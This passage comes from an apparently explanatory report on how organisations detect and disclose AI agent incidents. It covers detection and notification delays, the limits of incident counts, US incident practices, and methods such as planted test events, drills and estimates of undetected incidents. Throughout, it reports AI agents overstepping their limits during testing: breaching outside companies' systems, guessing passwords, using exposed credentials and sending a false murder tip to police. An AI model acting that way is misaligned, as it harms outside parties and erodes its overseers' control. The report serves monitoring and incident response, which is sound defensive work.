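Now suppose that 20% of incidents happen in a test environment that none of the four covers. To notice half of all incidents overall, each source must catch 62.5% of the rest. The share that all four miss is then

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375⁴ ≈ 22%.

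Each source looks exactly as good as before when measured alone, but the company misses more than three times as many incidents.

A shared supplier can cause the same failure at several companies. The Tribune reports that Irregular also took part in the evaluations that led to similar breaches disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic had described the same two faults in its own tests, an open connection and a fictional target that shared a real company's name. The developers had separate staff and monitors but relied on the same firm's test environments. Irregular says it has fixed all known issues on its side.

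When Anthropic reported its cases in July, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that disclosures from two laboratories in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Disclosures from four laboratories look more like an industry pattern, but they are not four independent observations if the same supplier was involved in each.

Thapa and colleagues warn of a similar problem in critical infrastructure, where otherwise independent operators may rely on the same models, software and data. Their warning is conceptual and isn't based on incident data.

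### Time to detect and time to disclose

Published figures often combine two delays. The time to detect is the time between the event and the developer learning of it, and better monitoring can shorten this delay. The time to notify is the time between the developer learning of the event and telling the affected party, and it depends on people deciding to send a message. Public disclosure may come even later.

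| Case | Event | Developer learned of it | Time to detect | Affected party told | Time to notify | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hacking tests | April (earliest) | 24 July | About three months | From 27 July | 3 days or more | 30 July |
| Gemini | May | Late July | Two to three months | Date not published | Unknown | 18 September |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | At most 54 days | 10 September | At least 29 days | Late September |
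| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | 7 October | 9 days | 9 October |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Detection took 72 of the 81 days they waited, so a faster decision to tell them could have saved at most nine days.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said 84 days passed between the breach and the notice in the Medicare case. That figure combines the date of the breach in US time, 18 June, with the date of the email in Australian time, 10 September. The gap is 83 days if both dates are in the same country's time.

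TechRadar's "roughly four months" for Gemini runs until Google's public confirmation. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* dates that confirmation to Friday, 18 September, 110 to 140 days after the breaches. The three companies may have found out much sooner, because Google said it had informed them and Irregular said they were contacted during its investigation.

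In the first three rows of the table, later events were detected faster. All three discoveries followed the July news about Hugging Face, so the delays mainly reflect how long before that news each event happened, rather than rapid improvement in monitoring between April and June. Without the news, the delays would probably have been longer.

OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notice in the Medicare case to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable, since a false report wastes the recipient's time. But a useful first notice needs only the date, the system affected and the name of someone to call, and the developer can keep investigating after sending it.

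OpenAI has since accepted this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, telling the inquiry on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that, the week before, the company had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. The article doesn't specify whether the 48 hours started with the hack or with its discovery.

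OpenAI is also searching its agents' tests back to November 2025. Any incident it finds from then will have taken many months to detect, so the average time to detect could rise even while its live monitoring improves. Companies should therefore report time to detect separately for incidents found live and those found in old records.

Manifold Security, which sells security for AI, has compiled the broadest of these counts. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes Manifold's ledger of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Disclosures gave the exact model and version for only 12% of the incidents, or about seven, and a full account of the root cause for 24%. A company that rents a model can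 therefore seldom tell from a disclosure whether it runs the same version.

The 70 days covers both detection and disclosure, so we can't tell from it which was slow. The ledger also leaves out incidents that nobody has disclosed. Suppose there are 20 more from the same period, and all will take longer to emerge than most of the 59. The true median would then be the 40th-shortest delay in the ledger instead of the 30th. Incidents from August and September 2026 could enter the ledger only if they were disclosed quickly, which lowers its median further. But minor incidents that are reported quickly may attract little notice and never reach the ledger, which would raise its median.

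Counts also vary with the definition. The Mitiga executive who wrote the TechRadar article counts roughly 30 incidents disclosed by four laboratories between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He estimates the real number at more than 80, based on his own tally of reports. Mitiga and Manifold both sell products in this market, and neither count measures how often agents misbehave.

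### Do the US practices overlook identity and victims?

According to the same article, the October practices leave identity (an agent's accounts and access tokens) out of the layers to monitor and also overlook victims. They mainly address organisations that train or evaluate agents, but none of the outside parties harmed in the disclosed incidents was doing either when an agent reached it.

The criticism about identity is right about monitoring but too broad for the document as a whole. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should limit each agent's access to what its task needs. iXBT's *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), a Russian summary, also lists revoking credentials after an incident and zero-trust architecture, in which a system checks every request, including those from inside.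 According to ExecutiveGov, the document refers to a NIST report on protecting identity tokens. The agencies therefore cover restricting access and revoking credentials, but apparently not monitoring identity.

Identity records would have helped in only some of the cases. Gemini guessed a password and used exposed credentials, and both can show up in a company's login records. The Medicare agent needed no account or password, and anyone could use the Philadelphia form. Catching those two would have required monitoring the agents' actions or outgoing traffic.

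The practices do include duties towards victims. The TechRadar article notes that laboratories should notify affected parties under Practice 8.1. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists inbound reporting channels among the preparations, which would let a victim contact the laboratory first. The critic wants a procedure for the victim, and would have to find it elsewhere. The criticism fairly describes the document's limited scope, though the agencies stated that scope openly.

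He proposes adding notification terms to every contract with an agent vendor, which would help customers but not an organisation that an agent reached by chance, as happened in Philadelphia. He also advises organisations to make themselves easy for a laboratory to find. Services Australia had a public mailbox for such reports, so it matters more that somebody reads the mailbox several times a day and knows whom to call.

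His suggestion that companies publish near-misses deserves more attention. A laboratory can see what its agent tried to do to someone else's system, but often only that system's owner can see the effect. Under the US practices, organisations can voluntarily share near-misses with NIST and the NSA. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk fields systematically collect reports of near-misses, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

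### A table of harms and sources

A company can look for gaps before an incident by listing the harms it fears and checking which sources would detect each one. It first needs an inventory of its AI systems, including those in testing. Saul (2026), who leads incident response for customers at Amazon Web Services, recommends cataloguing each system's accounts and keys, mapping where its data comes from and goes, and writing down how it fails. Saul gives no results to support this advice, but responders would otherwise have to research this information during an incident.

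The table below is an invented example for the insurer whose assistant leaked policy records. "Caught a test" means the source detected a planted event in the past six months. "Untested" means the insurer has something that should work but has not tested it.

| Harm | Evaluations | Production monitors | Threat intelligence | Red team | What the sources share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant emails a policy record to a stranger | Caught a test | Caught a test | Untested | Caught a test | The mail server's log |
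| An agent in testing contacts an outsider | None | Untested | None | None | The test network's settings |
| Staff paste claims into an unapproved chatbot | None | Untested | None | None | Sensors on company laptops only |
| The claims model underpays one group | Untested | None | None | None | One sample of old claims |
| A supplier's agent misuses its access to files | None | Untested | Untested | None | Transcripts that the supplier holds |

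Nine of the 20 cells have some detection, but only three have evidence that it works. All three are in the first row, which covers the harm the insurer has already experienced. This is a common result of learning only from incidents.

The insurer should aim for two tested sources for each serious harm, with no weakness in common, rather than try to fill every cell. Threat intelligence, for example, is unlikely to reveal that the insurer's own claims model underpays people, because no attacker is involved. In the second row, the insurer could add a log of the test network's outgoing traffic at little cost. The log should come from a device outside the test environment, so the mistake that opens the connection can't also switch off the log.

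### Planting test events

Each cell in the table is an unverified claim until somebody tests it. To test detection of a test agent that contacts outsiders, the insurer can have an agent send a form to a website the insurer owns. To test detection of a leak through a supplier, it can place an invented file where the supplier's agent shouldn't look, then open the file from the agent's account. To test threat intelligence, a manager can give the analysts a realistic report of a technique and see whether it leads to a log search.

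It takes far fewer events to find a missing monitor than to measure a working one. If a monitor with 80% recall covers a system, it will miss three independent events in a row only

0.2³ = 0.8%

of the time. Three misses therefore mean that the monitor almost certainly doesn't cover that system, or works much worse there than the team believes. With 120 test events, the insurer learns more by planting three in each of 40 systems than by planting all 120 in its customer assistant. As in a red-team exercise, it should record whether a responder acted as well as whether an alert appeared.

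The insurer should also plant test reports in the channels that outsiders use. It could have someone it trusts outside the company email its security mailbox at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday to report that an AI agent has broken into one of its systems. If nobody reads the email until Friday afternoon, the insurer has found a gap in how it checks the mailbox, which fixing a monitor would not close.

Planted events can't reveal a harm that nobody has thought of. Before July 2026, a team at Anthropic listing what its agents might do wrong could easily have left out false tips about murders.

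### Drills across organisations

Drills can test the parts of detection that depend on other people. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists information sharing and companies' response procedures among the objectives of the two exercises behind the agency's collaboration playbook. A drill to find detection gaps should begin earlier, with an ambiguous signal that nobody has yet recognised as an incident.

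The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, suggests two harder scenarios in a self-assessment for companies. In one, a supplier's internal test breaches the company's systems, and staff have to work out whom to call, what to request and what they owe customers. In the other, two severe incidents happen in the same week. The Medicare documents show why the first is worth practising. Nine days after OpenAI's email, a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute, and nobody had.

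A company can also run a small drill with each organisation that holds its evidence. For example, it picks a random test run from last month, asks the evaluation partner for the full transcript and network log, and times the response. If the partner needs a week or has already deleted the log, the company should change the contract before it has to investigate a real incident.

### Counting what outsiders found first

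For each confirmed incident, the company should record who noticed it first. If outsiders noticed a large share of them first, the company's own sources are missing things that customers or strangers can see.

These reports can also help estimate how many incidents nobody has noticed. Suppose a company's own sources found 30 incidents in a year and outsiders reported 20, of which the company had already found 12. Its sources therefore caught 12 of the 20 that outsiders saw, or 60%. If they caught the same share of all incidents, the total was

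30 / 0.6 = 50.

The company and the outsiders together know of 38 (30 + 20 − 12), which leaves about 12 that nobody has found. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the 60% runs from about 39% to 78%, so the total could be anywhere from 38 to about 78.

The estimate also assumes that an incident outsiders notice is no easier for the company to find than any other. But outsiders and the company both tend to find conspicuous incidents, so the estimate overstates the company's recall and understates the total number of incidents. The calculation works only if staff record outside reports of incidents they already know about. If they discard those reports as duplicates, the 12 shared incidents disappear from the count.

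A company may receive few outside reports because the organisations affected haven't recognised the incidents. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed its models inside their systems, and the Philadelphia police had the false tip for 81 days without knowing what it was. A company that has received no reports should first send a test report to check that its reporting channel works.
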